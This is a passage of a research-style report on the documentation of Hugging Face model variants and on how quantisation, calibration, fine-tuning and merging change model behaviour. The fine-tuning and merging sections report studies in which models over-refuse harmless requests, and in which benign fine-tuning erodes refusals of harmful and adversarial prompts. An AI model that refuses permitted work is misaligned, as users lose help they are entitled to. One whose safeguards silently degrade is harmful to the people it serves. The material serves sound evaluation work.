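Ajibode and colleagues started with the 196,211 language models on the site on 17 March 2024. They removed 73% of them, mostly because they couldn't identify a base model, and then another 800 whose size they couldn't establish, which left 52,227. They wanted to exclude toy models and experiments, but the filter also removed many of the worst-documented models.

They then searched each repository's name, configuration file and tags for words that indicate a modification method:

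| Where they found a method | Share of the 52,227 models |
|---|---|
| Repository name only | 8.51% |
| Configuration file only | 13.90% |
| Tags only | 1.17% |
| More than one of these | 5.70% |
| Nowhere | 70.72% |

(The paper's introduction puts the share with a stated method at 17%. The figures here come from its results section.)

The 70.72% of models with no stated method may include some whose publishers described the method in the model card. The search didn't include the text of the cards, because some models have no card and others require the owner's permission to view it. The list of search terms was also short, with only "finetuned" and "ft" for fine-tuning. The terms given for quantisation include "4bit", "int8" and "awq", but not GGUF or GPTQ. GPTQ is a common quantisation method, which the paper elsewhere lists under "training mechanism". The list has no terms for adapters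 or merges. Northgate's Tenancy-8B, the invented fine-tune from the previous section, would have counted as a model with no stated method however carefully Northgate had written its card.

The configuration files cause an error in the other direction. Nearly all the indications in them were entries such as "float16", which the study counted as quantisation. Developers routinely train and release models in 16-bit formats, so the entry usually describes how the file stores its numbers and needn't mean that anyone converted an existing model. A publisher who fine-tuned a model, saved it in float16 and didn't mention the fine-tuning would count as having disclosed a quantisation. Excluding the models in the second row of the table lowers the share with a stated method from 29.3% to 15.4%.

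Excluding models whose method is stated only in a configuration entry also changes which method looks most common. Ajibode and colleagues report that, of the 15,287 models with a stated method, 69.3% (about 10,600) were quantised and 29.6% (about 4,500) were fine-tuned. About 7,300 of the quantised models have only the configuration entry. Without them, about 3,300 quantised models remain, and fine-tuning becomes the most common method.

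The two errors have opposite effects, and the published figures are not enough to calculate the net effect. The study does show that a user who searched or filtered by names and tags in March 2024 could find the method for only about 15% of these models, even if many more publishers had described it in prose.

Most of the "base models" the paper counts are architectures, because the researchers took them from the "model_type" field. The paper reports that all 52,227 models derive from 299 base models, that the 15 most common account for 85.8% of the models, and that Llama is the most common at 19.45%. Its finding that 98% of the models have configuration files detailing the base model likewise means only that 98% have a file that names an architecture. Another field in the same file, "name_or_path", can hold the immediate parent, but the researchers didn't use it.

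### Names and versions

Many users see the repository's name first, and publishers include many details in it. Ajibode and colleagues manually analyzed 384 names and found 12 kinds of component in 148 different combinations. About 40% of the names included a base model, 34% a size, and only about 5% a version.

Names with certain components went with more downloads:

| The name includes | Average downloads per model |
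|---|---|
| Size but not base model | 1,163 |
| Both | 314 |
| Base model but not size | 102 |
| Neither | 67 |

In the table, models with both components in their names had far fewer downloads than models with only a size, which fits poorly with Ajibode and colleagues' suggestion that users may be looking for clear names. More likely, well-known original releases tend to have names like "Falcon-7B", with a size and no base model, and people would download them under almost any name. A few very popular models can also dominate an average. The length of the name made no difference. Only an experiment could show whether better documentation attracts users, and Liang and colleagues have run one with model cards.

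In the full sample, 3,471 models (6.64%) had a version such as "v2" in the name. Of the 1,282,874 file changes the researchers counted in these repositories, 524,419 (about 41%) affected weight files. A user who tests a model in January and downloads it again in March can therefore get different weights under the same name. The abstract describes the 41% differently, as the share of weight changes that names and documentation don't reflect.

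Still, 524,419 is far too high as a count of undeclared versions. The study counted each changed file as a potential version, but training software can upload a new checkpoint every few hours, and a publisher may have intended a week of these uploads as a single release.

Version numbers were weak evidence even where publishers used them. Ajibode and colleagues sampled 330 major versions, such as v2, and 288 minor ones, such as v1.2, and looked for an earlier or later version from the same owner. They found none for 57% of the major versions and 65% of the minor ones. The base model differed in 13% of the major pairs they found, so a user can't assume that v2 descends from the same model as v1. The weight files differed in size in 67% of the major pairs and 48% of the minor ones. The researchers assumed that files of the same size meant no substantial change, which is a poor assumption for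 fine-tuned models because a completely retrained v2 can be the same size as v1.

### Model cards

A third of the 52,227 language models had no model card. Quantised models had a card more often than fine-tuned models (74.5% against 68.6%). The true share without a card may be a little smaller, because Ajibode and colleagues' script counted a card as missing when it found no metadata block, and a publisher can write a card without that block.

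A much larger count gave almost the same result. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the metadata of 1.86 million models of every kind, then tried to download their cards and found them for 67.04%. Half the cards had fewer than about 240 words, while the longest had 2.8 million. Older studies cited by Ajibode and colleagues found cards for 39.6% of about 55,000 models and 53.4% of about 239,000. Coverage has probably improved, although the samples differ.

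Laufer and colleagues also used the lineage tags to build family trees. The tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, has 147 members in five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct descendants, of which 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are quantisations. Only two of them, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own.

Laufer and colleagues used the trees to compare each variant's card with its parent's. On average the parent's card was about twice as long, a difference of about 5,000 characters. About 30% of the derived models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These words appeared on the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not merges and quantised models, so the researchers attribute them to training software. They conclude that documentation gets thinner from one generation to the next.

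Length is a crude measure of disclosure. Someone who quantises a model, links to the original card and adds one paragraph about the calibration data has disclosed more about the modification than someone who copies 3,000 words about the original. Automatic text can also be informative about a model's lineage. Two researchers on the Ajibode study checked 379 cards for training data and disagreed about only one. It described the model as a "fine-tuned version of bert-base-uncased on an unknown dataset", and one of them had taken "Unknown" for the dataset's name. The wording is standard output from Hugging Face's training software. It gives the base model and the method, which many people leave out when they write a card themselves, but not the dataset, which the software could not detect.

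Laufer and colleagues also compared the metadata of related fine-tunes by the terms it contained, and found that two variants of the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Publishers of variants tend to make similar changes to the parent's metadata. For example, they list fewer languages and often a different licence. Shared software may also help explain this pattern.

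Laufer and colleagues found that nearly all models in family trees have cards, and that missing cards are far more common among models outside them. This difference is to be expected, because publishers normally declare a parent in the metadata at the top of the card, so a model without a card is unlikely to be placed in a tree. Because the trees depend on these declarations, the comparison of parents and children covers only publishers who declared a parent. If the others write even less, documentation declines more from parent to child than the trees suggest.

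### Training details and test results

Publishers disclose the recipe less often than the base model and the method, which are easier to state, and they seldom report how well the modified model works. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) summarises an analysis of 32,111 model cards by Liang and colleagues, in which the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation were among the least complete. A missing evaluation matters more for a variant, because its card may contain only scores copied from its base model.

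The latest large count dates from July 2026. Erfan and colleagues began with records of 2,942,466 models and kept the 97,940 that had more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the total. They ran the OWASP tool described in the previous section on each of these and counted the fields it managed to fill:

| Field | Share of the 97,940 models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
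| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Link to a paper | 13.5% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |

Since the tool misses some of what publishers write, the differences between groups of models are probably more reliable than the percentages themselves. The tool found a statement of limitations for 49% of the models where it also found both a paper and a dataset, compared with 7% of those where it found neither. Publishers who document one part of their work evidently tend to document the rest.

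Erfan and colleagues also collected base-model information from Hugging Face, but they don't report how often it was present. Their study, the most recent broad measure of documentation, therefore can't show how many variants have a stated base model.

Information missing from a model card may be published elsewhere. The OWASP tool found the technical paper for one version of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, but still listed the model's energy consumption as missing, even though the paper gives it as 131 megawatt-hours. Xu and colleagues, who report this example, wanted to measure how much an audit misses when it covers only the card. They took 26 code-writing models from 10 publishers and looked for evidence on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as consent, licensing, wages and energy use.

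For each document and aspect, a language model answered five yes-or-no questions. They ranged from whether the document mentions the aspect at all to whether it offers something a reader can verify, such as a figure or a link. The score was the number of yeses before the first no. On a sample of 230 scores, people who judged the same documents gave exactly the same score about three quarters of the time. The average rose as Xu and colleagues added documents:

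| Documents included | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Model card only | 1.77 |
| Plus the publisher's own documents listed in the metadata | 2.58 |
| Plus the publisher's own documents linked in the card's text | 2.71 |
| Plus documents by other people | 2.82 |

Cards alone also gave the wrong impression of how disclosure was changing. Xu and colleagues looked for large changes in disclosure between successive releases in the same family. Based on the cards alone, disclosure got worse in 14 cases and better in 7. With all the documents included, it got worse in 7 and better in 16.

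This correction should not be applied to variants in general. *ES-Trace* measures ethical sourcing rather than modification, covers models from organisations that mostly publish technical papers, and excludes quantised and converted copies. A volunteer who uploads a 4-bit file has usually written no paper, so the model card is probably the only documentation. Linked documents can also describe something other than the model. For example, the metadata of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 links to a paper on DeepSeekMoE, an underlying technique. This risk is greater for variants, because the most detailed document available is often about the parent model.

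### The models that people download

A percentage of all repositories mostly describes models that hardly anyone uses. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* reports that only 7.7% of the models it counted had received even one "like". Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models, about 0.15% of those on the site, accounted for half of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. If those models were well documented, most users would rarely encounter gaps in documentation.

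Popular models have better metadata. *TensorDex* sorted repositories by downloads and found lineage metadata missing from 54.3% of the top fifth, compared with more than 88% of those below the 40th percentile. But the top fifth contains 550,000 of the 2.75 million repositories, so even this group consists largely of obscure models. It may also include a larger share of original models, which have no parent to list.

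Training data shows a similar pattern. Ajibode and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pepe and colleagues in which 14% of models had a dataset tag, while 61% of a sample of the most downloaded models had documented training data. Popular models may be better documented, but the gap may also reflect the method, because Pepe and colleagues checked the popular models by hand. Reading the documentation turns up more than searching tags does, whatever the model's popularity.

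Longpre and colleagues came closest to a proper survey of the models that matter. They took the 200 most downloaded models of each week, which yielded the 2,875, and paid trained annotators to read the cards and, where necessary, papers and code repositories. The annotators recorded whether each model derived from another, which methods its developers had used and whether they had disclosed the training data. Weighted by downloads, the results show a steep decline in openness:

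| Share of downloads going to models with | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data disclosed and publicly available | 79.3% | 39.8% |
| No disclosure of training data | 9.8% | 43.1% |
| No documented licence | 17.3% | 31.2% |
| Quantisation among the methods | 0.0% | 12.2% |

Part of the decline may come from the annotation rules. For a derived model, annotators considered only the data used for the modification. If someone published a variant of BERT, an older Google model with well-documented training data, and mentioned no additional data, the annotators had to label it "Not disclosed". Read literally, this rule also covers a plain quantised copy, which needs no new data. Quantised models grew from almost nothing to 12% of downloads over the same period, so the rule could explain at most about a third of the rise in undisclosed data.

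Some popular repositories also have uninformative names. Longpre and colleagues list the ten most downloaded repositories of all time, counting only downloads within a year of a model's creation. The list includes "fav_models", "misc" and "dependencies".

Longpre and colleagues don't report how many of the popular variants have an unstated parent, and their method would have trouble detecting such variants. Because the annotators worked from documents, they would have recorded a fine-tuned version of someone else's model as an original if its publisher had described it everywhere as trained from scratch.

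### Whether the entries are true

Every survey described here shares that weakness, because the researchers counted statements without checking a representative sample of stated parents against the weights. Ajibode and colleagues did verify 50 of their automatically identified base models by hand, but that tested whether their script had read the configuration files correctly, not whether the files were right.

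Errors in this metadata are likely because, according to *TensorDex*, users frequently copy it from other repositories or edit the fields in ways that break the true lineage. Copying can raise the disclosure rates that surveys report while making the metadata less accurate. If someone copied Tenancy-8B's entire card into the repository of an unrelated model, a survey would count that model as having a card, a licence and a named parent.

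## Controlled comparisons: how far a variant departs from its base model

The more a modification changes a model, the more the base model's benchmark scores can mislead the variant's users. Researchers can measure this change by modifying a model in a known way and running the same tests on both versions. Because they choose the modifications themselves, their results show how large the differences can be, but not how often such differences occur among published variants.

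### Eight, four, three and two bits

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, made 76 quantised versions of ten models and ran them on 11 benchmarks. Because a model can score 25% on a four-choice test by guessing, they report how much of the original's lead over guessing a quantised version keeps:

retention = 100 × (quantised accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

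If the original scores 65% on a four-choice test and the quantised version scores 55%, retention is 30/40, or 75%. These are the averages for Qwen3 models of five sizes, all quantised with GPTQ:

| Bits per weight | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
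| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

The models lost no performance at 8 bits and almost all of it at 2 bits. In between, the loss depended heavily on model size. Quantising to 4 bits did little harm to the 14B model but badly degraded the 0.6B model from the same family.

The quantisation method made as much difference as size. At 3 bits, Llama-3-8B kept 39.3% of its lead with plain rounding, 67.5% with GPTQ, 73.4% with AWQ and 88.5% with SpQR, which stores unusual weights at higher precision. At 4 bits, the same methods all kept between 90% and 98%. At least for a model of this size, a file name ending in "4bit" therefore gives a user a much better idea of how much of the lead remains than one ending in "3bit", where the methods differ by almost 50 points.

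Zhou and colleagues also looked for the reason that small models suffer more. They compared the numbers inside the original and quantised models layer by layer, and found that a simple recurrence describes the error well:

R(next layer) ≈ G × R(this layer) + Q

R is the size of the accumulated error relative to the correct values, Q is the new error from rounding a layer's weights, and G is the factor by which that layer amplifies the error it receives. In the smaller Qwen3 models, G stays above 1 through the middle layers. A G of 1.1 over ten layers would multiply an error by 2.6. The larger models mostly pass errors on unchanged or shrink them slightly, and add less new error at each layer.

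The same rounding errors do more damage on some tasks than on others. The 3-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B kept 55% of its lead on commonsense questions but only 16% on tests of knowledge. Kurt found a similar unevenness in the formats that llama.cpp users download, all made from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage:

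| Format | Reduction in size | Average of five benchmarks | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | – | 69.47 | 77.63 | 72.51 |
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 47% | 69.41 | 77.48 | 72.52 |
| Q5_0 (5-bit) | 65% | 69.92 | 79.08 | 72.63 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 69% | 69.15 | 77.41 | 72.35 |
| Q4_0 (4-bit) | 71% | 67.98 | 75.66 | 71.88 |
| Q3_K_L (3-bit) | 73% | 68.78 | 74.07 | 73.54 |
| Q3_K_S (3-bit) | 77% | 65.49 | 68.31 | 71.87 |

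A user of the Q4_K_M file could have taken the original's scores almost at face value. A user of Q3_K_S could have done so for HellaSwag but would have been nine points out on GSM8K. One of the 3-bit formats even beat one of the 4-bit formats on average. (The 5-bit file also beat the original, which Kurt sensibly warns may be noise.)

Quantizing a model to 8 bits can also make it perform much worse. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that most losses at 4 and 8 bits were between 1% and 4%, but that an 8-bit version of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 17% on judging the sentiment of film reviews. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% of questions correctly at 16 bits, 92.1% at 4 bits and only 65.1% at 8 bits. The number of bits can't explain why the 8-bit version did worse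 than the 4-bit one, so the cause must be the particular 8-bit method, its software or how they interact with this model. If the model card had said only "8-bit", it would have given users false reassurance, because that version was the least accurate of the three.

### Answers that change while the average stays put

Two models with the same accuracy can get different questions right. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model from Cloudflare that picks one option from a fixed list, such as which of 77 kinds of request a bank customer is making. On 31,275 questions, a 4-bit copy in the Q4_K_M format got six fewer right than the original. It got 436 questions wrong that the original had got right and, by subtraction, 430 right that the original had got wrong. Including changes from one wrong answer to another,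 about 1,000 answers differed. A business that had built its procedures around the original's decisions would find 3.2% of them different, and could not have predicted this from the accuracy scores.

Some changes of this kind have nothing to do with quantisation. A different program may add up numbers in a different order, and a near-tie can then go the other way. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured these effects on 2,400 questions, for Clef and for a smaller sibling with 9 billion parameters:

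| What changed | Answers that changed, 9B | Answers that changed, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except a restart of the server | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| Program, batch size or low-level code | 0.25–0.42% | 0.54–0.67% |
| 8-bit, Q8_0 | 0.88% | 1.04% |
| 8-bit, FP8 | 2.12% | 1.62% |
| 4-bit, Q4_K_M | 5.79% | 3.50% |
| 4-bit, NVFP4 | 5.79% | 5.67% |

The effects of 4-bit quantisation are far larger than any caused by restarts or differences in software. The Q8_0 effect is hardly larger than that of the noisiest restart, which happened with the NVFP4 files. Restarting llama.cpp changed no answers. So if a publisher reports that 1% of answers differ after 8-bit quantisation, a reader needs to know whether both versions ran in the same program.

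Most of the answers that change are ones the original model was nearly undecided about. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) models this for reward models, which score answers so that a developer can tell which of two is better. Suppose the original prefers one answer by a margin m, and quantisation adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ. The probability that the preference reverses is then

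P(reversal) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of one σ the probability is about 16%, and with two σ it is about 2%. The formula overestimated the total number of reversals in all 30 settings tested, but in every setting at least 88.9% of the reversals did fall within two σ.

This also explains why the same rounding can change few of one model's judgements but many of another's. About a third of Qwen2.5-7B's judgements fell within two σ, and 4-bit rounding changed 6.4% of all its judgements. Its accuracy rose by only 0.07 points, because 94 judgements went from right to wrong and 96 from wrong to right. For Qwen2.5-3B, 90% of judgements fell within two σ, and 37.6% of all judgements changed.

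*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in general-purpose models. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with 1,838 questions, quantising Llama-3.1-8B to Q4_0 lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 77.2%, but 75 answers (4.08%) switched between right and wrong. The paper also reports cases where counting changed answers fails. Two small models, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, answered "true" to every question on BoolQ, a reading test. Because they weren't distinguishing between questions, they scored 62.2% at every precision down to 2 bits and no answers changed.

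A publisher could instead report how far the model's probabilities moved. The total variation distance measures this as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for every possible next token (a word or word fragment). On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Qamar and colleagues measured a distance of 0.055 for a Q4_K version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.221 for a Q4_0 version of nearly the same size, although their accuracies were 32.2% and 32.1%. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared this distance with changes in the most likely next token across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of cases in which that token changed was close to the total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL divergence, the usual measure in reports on compressed models, was less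 reliable. When two compression methods differed clearly in how many tokens they changed, KL divergence ranked them in the wrong order in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation.

Multiple-choice tests fail to detect much of this movement. For Teuken-7B, a European model, the Q4_0 version's distance on PIQA was 0.56, but fewer than 5% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Most of the probability evidently moved among tokens that didn't affect the choice between the two answers. Someone using the model to write free text would probably notice more of the difference.

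### Calibration data

The worked example gave only the name of the calibration text for pennyweight's 4-bit file. Two recent studies have conflicting findings on how much a user loses without the text itself.

He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, quantised Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 4 bits and changed only the calibration text. These are Llama's results with GPTQ:

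| Calibration text | Common sense | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText (encyclopedia articles) | 65.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| MathQA | 63.2 | 36.9 | 32.2 |
| CodeQA | 62.8 | 29.8 | 39.3 |

In each column, the best score comes from calibration text on the same subject. Calibrating on maths questions instead of code questions changed the code score by seven points, with the same model, method and number of bits.

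The language of the text mattered even more. Llama's maths score was 16.7 with Japanese text and 31.2 with English. The exact gap is uncertain because the English text supposedly came from C4, a collection of web pages, but its scores in the table are identical to those for WikiText, so the paper may have mislabelled one of them. Qwen was much less sensitive to language, at least between English and Chinese.

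More calibration text didn't reliably help. Qwen's code score with GPTQ fell from 57.7 with 16 samples to 34.0 with 128. He et al. suggest that the extra samples may have included unsuitable ones. If so, readers couldn't predict the score even from a model card that named the right collection, and the publisher would have to list the actual samples.

Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026), in *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, found that the choice of calibration text had almost no effect at 4 bits. They compared general text with a mixture that added training questions from several benchmarks, using six models, ten tasks and four random draws of text for each comparison. At 4 bits, the average accuracy for the four main methods changed by between −0.08 and +0.01 points. At 2 bits, the mixture helped some methods, including SignRound V2, which adjusts the rounding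 over many passes. It gained 1.83 points on average and improved on all six models. GPTQ and AWQ did so badly at 2 bits that changing the text didn't help, except that GPTQ gained 2.33 points on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

The choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues tested neither maths nor code generation, where He and colleagues saw the largest effects. But He and colleagues also found a spread of six points on commonsense questions, which both studies covered. The results probably differ there because He and colleagues replaced the calibration text completely, while 128 of the 208 documents in the 2026 mixture were still general text. Averaging over several draws would also have removed some of the random variation.

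A user who runs a 4-bit model on everyday English questions can probably ignore the calibration text if it was ordinary English prose. Someone who wants the model for programming, or who suspects that the publisher calibrated it in another language, has good reason to ask what text was used. At 2 bits, the text matters for everyday questions too, and its subject matters more than its factual accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues marked wrong answers as correct in the calibration questions, they still kept about 90% of the gain. Neither study tested llama.cpp's importance matrix, so pennyweight's users would have to extrapolate.

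He and colleagues also tested pruning, which reduced performance far more than 4-bit quantisation. With WikiText for calibration, Llama scored 15.3 on code after half its weights were removed, compared with 34.8 for the GPTQ version. Calibrating on maths questions raised the pruned model's maths score from 19.2 to 23.6, still well below the quantised model's.

### Fine-tuning

Developers of chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, and they often publish the results of safety tests. Those results may not hold for a fine-tuned version. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues, among others, with showing in 2023 that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training.

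Newer models also give more harmful answers after fine-tuning on ordinary data. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a test of three models fine-tuned on Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1, their answers to harmful requests averaged 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.20 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The paper calls the increase over the original models substantial. The larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one.

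Narrower training data can have this effect too. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that adapters trained on GSM8K's maths problems considerably weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful examples did. School maths does not look like a safety risk, so a publisher who trained such an adapter would have no obvious reason to repeat the base model's safety tests. According to *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), models fine-tuned for a particular field often refuse far fewer harmful requests than their base models. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate would therefore be a poor guide to that of Northgate's tenancy model.

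Even fine-tuning for safety can lower a model's refusal rate. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model, to grade medical prompts by how harmful they are. Its grading accuracy rose from 0.3% to 77.0%, but its refusal rate on harmful prompts written to get around safeguards fell from 28.7% to 0.8%. The drop may overstate the danger, because a model trained to answer with a grade may respond to a harmful prompt by grading it, which is not a refusal but doesn't help anyone do harm. Either way, the variant refuses these prompts far less often than a user familiar with the base model would expect.

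Choudhary and colleagues trained a second copy of the same base model to refuse such prompts, and its refusal rate rose to 88.0%. However, the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 92.9% to 73.8%. A model card that reported only the improved refusal rate would be accurate, but users would still be surprised when the model refused about a quarter of their harmless requests.

A model can keep its general skills through heavy fine-tuning. In the Finnish study of health records, R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 94.8% at 16 bits, almost the same as Llama-3.1-70B's 95.3%. The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-70B by fine-tuning a later Llama model of the same size on the outputs of DeepSeek's own reasoning model. Fine-tuning of this kind can also improve scores. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 70.4% on MMLU for one of DeepSeek's Llama fine-tunes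 and 63.1% for an ordinary Llama model. Neither study compares a variant with its exact base model here, so these results can't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning.

### Merging

Choudhary and colleagues then merged their two fine-tuned models. The hope in merging is that the result will have the strengths of both parents, in this case one that recognises degrees of harm and one that refuses. They tried four standard methods and gave the parents equal weight each time:

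| Model | Grades harm correctly | Refuses adversarial prompts | Answers harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Parent trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Parent trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merge: linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merge: SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Merge: TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merge: DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

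All four merges kept most of the refusals but lost nearly all of the ability to grade prompts. There are four grades, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The merges also inherited some or all of the second parent's reluctance to answer harmless questions. If the publisher of such a merge correctly listed both parents and linked to their cards, a reader would reasonably but wrongly expect the model to be able to grade prompts.

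The two fine-tunes changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions (cosine similarity 0.011), so the changes did not oppose each other. But training for refusal moved each layer's weights four to five times as far as training for grading, and merging methods such as TIES are designed to favour larger changes.

The refusal model had also trained on about 29 times as much data as the grading model. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained it on an equal amount, three of the four merges still couldn't grade. DARE-TIES reached 20.0% on grading, but its refusal rate dropped to 29.2%, about the same as the untouched base model's, so it retained neither parent model's skill. Choudhary and colleagues tested only one small model and one pair of skills, and they call the work a case study. They didn't try unequal weights, which might have worked better.

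A different kind of merge averages a chat model with the base model it came from. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the share of the base model rose, scores on a test of toxic output, where higher is safer, fell towards the base model's level, roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed; Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model and adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model.

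This is a reasonable argument about risk to the public, but it doesn't help a user who chose the merge because of the chat model's safety scores. It also doesn't extend to merges in general. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that none of its parents did, and that nobody can test every input to find out.

### Several modifications together

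Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's score on some test by two points, and quantisation lowers the base model's score by three. If the losses add up, quantisation will also lower the fine-tune's score by three points, for a total loss of five. To check this, a researcher needs four versions of the model: the base model, the fine-tune, and a quantised copy of each.

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* comes close to this design. It applies the same quantisation methods to ordinary Llama and Qwen models and to relatives that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning. The table shows the change in MMLU accuracy, in points:

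| | Llama | DeepSeek's Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek's Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before quantisation | 63.1% | 70.4% | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| AWQ, 8-bit | −1.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | +1.7 | −4.1 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −4.6 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| AWQ, 3-bit | −20.5 | −9.7 | −5.1 | −2.5 |

At 8 bits, the losses were too small for the comparison to matter much. At 4 bits, the two Llama models differed by several points, but DeepSeek's version lost more with AWQ and the ordinary one lost more with GPTQ. At 3 bits, both of DeepSeek's models lost about half as much as their counterparts.

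The Finnish study found a much larger difference in the opposite direction. Eight-bit quantisation lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by 30.2 points and R1-Distill-Llama-70B's by 83.6 points, from 94.8% to 11.2%. A user who subtracted Llama's loss from the fine-tune's original score would have expected 64.6%, which is 53 points too high. The same calculation for DeepSeek's Llama on MMLU at 3 bits gives 49.9%, nearly 11 points below its actual score of 60.7%.

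## Tests of published files: running and rebuilding variants that people download

Ollama is a program for running models on one's own computer, and its makers keep an official library of ready-made GGUF files. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, ran all 305 files in this library that were code-writing chat models, were no larger than 8 GB and had a quantisation level in their names. Seven of them each solved at most 6 of 164 short programming tasks.

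### Seven files that can't program

Patodiya began with a quick screening test of 15 tasks. An earlier project had thoroughly tested 24 of the files, all from the Qwen2.5-Coder family, and 23 worked. Patodiya chose tasks that all 23 had solved, including a 3-bit version of the family's smallest model, which has half a billion weights. Any working file should therefore solve most of the tasks.

Fifty of the 305 files solved fewer than nine. Many were simply weak models. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, for example, did badly even at 16 bits. To set such models aside, Patodiya compared each file with versions of the same model at 6 bits or more. Seven files solved at most two tasks although the better versions typically solved at least eight, and Patodiya gave these seven the full set of 164 tasks:

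| Model | Weights | Formats that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 3 billion | Q2_K, Q3_K_S, Q3_K_M, Q3_K_L |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | Q2_K |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | One 2-bit and one 3-bit format |

The four Qwen files and the Phi file solved nothing on either an Nvidia graphics card or an Apple laptop. The 4-bit version of the same Qwen model worked normally.

The Qwen Q2_K file failed by writing until it hit the length limit on every task. Other files repeated short fragments, or retyped the problem in fluent English without writing the function. Patodiya tried to use simple statistics, such as length and repetition, to detect the five files that scored zero. The best rule caught three of them and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the working files. The other two, both 3-bit Qwen files, looked almost normal by these measures, and only running the code they generated revealed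 the problem.

A user would have had no warning. The Ollama library page for one of the failing files, *qwen2.5-coder:3b-instruct-q2_K*, advertises "significant improvements in code generation, code reasoning, and code fixing". That text describes the whole Qwen2.5-Coder series and is false for this file.

### A damaged file or an unsuitable recipe

In the first version of the study, Patodiya concluded that five of the seven files were defective and that the four Qwen files probably came from one bad conversion run. Patodiya had compared the files with other publishers' versions of the same models, in the same format or the nearest one available. The other versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved between 8 and 14 of the 15 screening tasks, and the other version of Phi-3.5-mini solved 6, which suggested that Ollama's copies were damaged. The other versions of Llama-3.2-1B failed too, so Patodiya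 attributed the failures of Ollama's two Llama files to compressing a very small model too much.

The comparison was supposed to change only the publisher, but the files were made with different recipes, even though both were called Q3_K_M. The comparison therefore couldn't distinguish a damaged file from an intact one made with a recipe that didn't suit the model.

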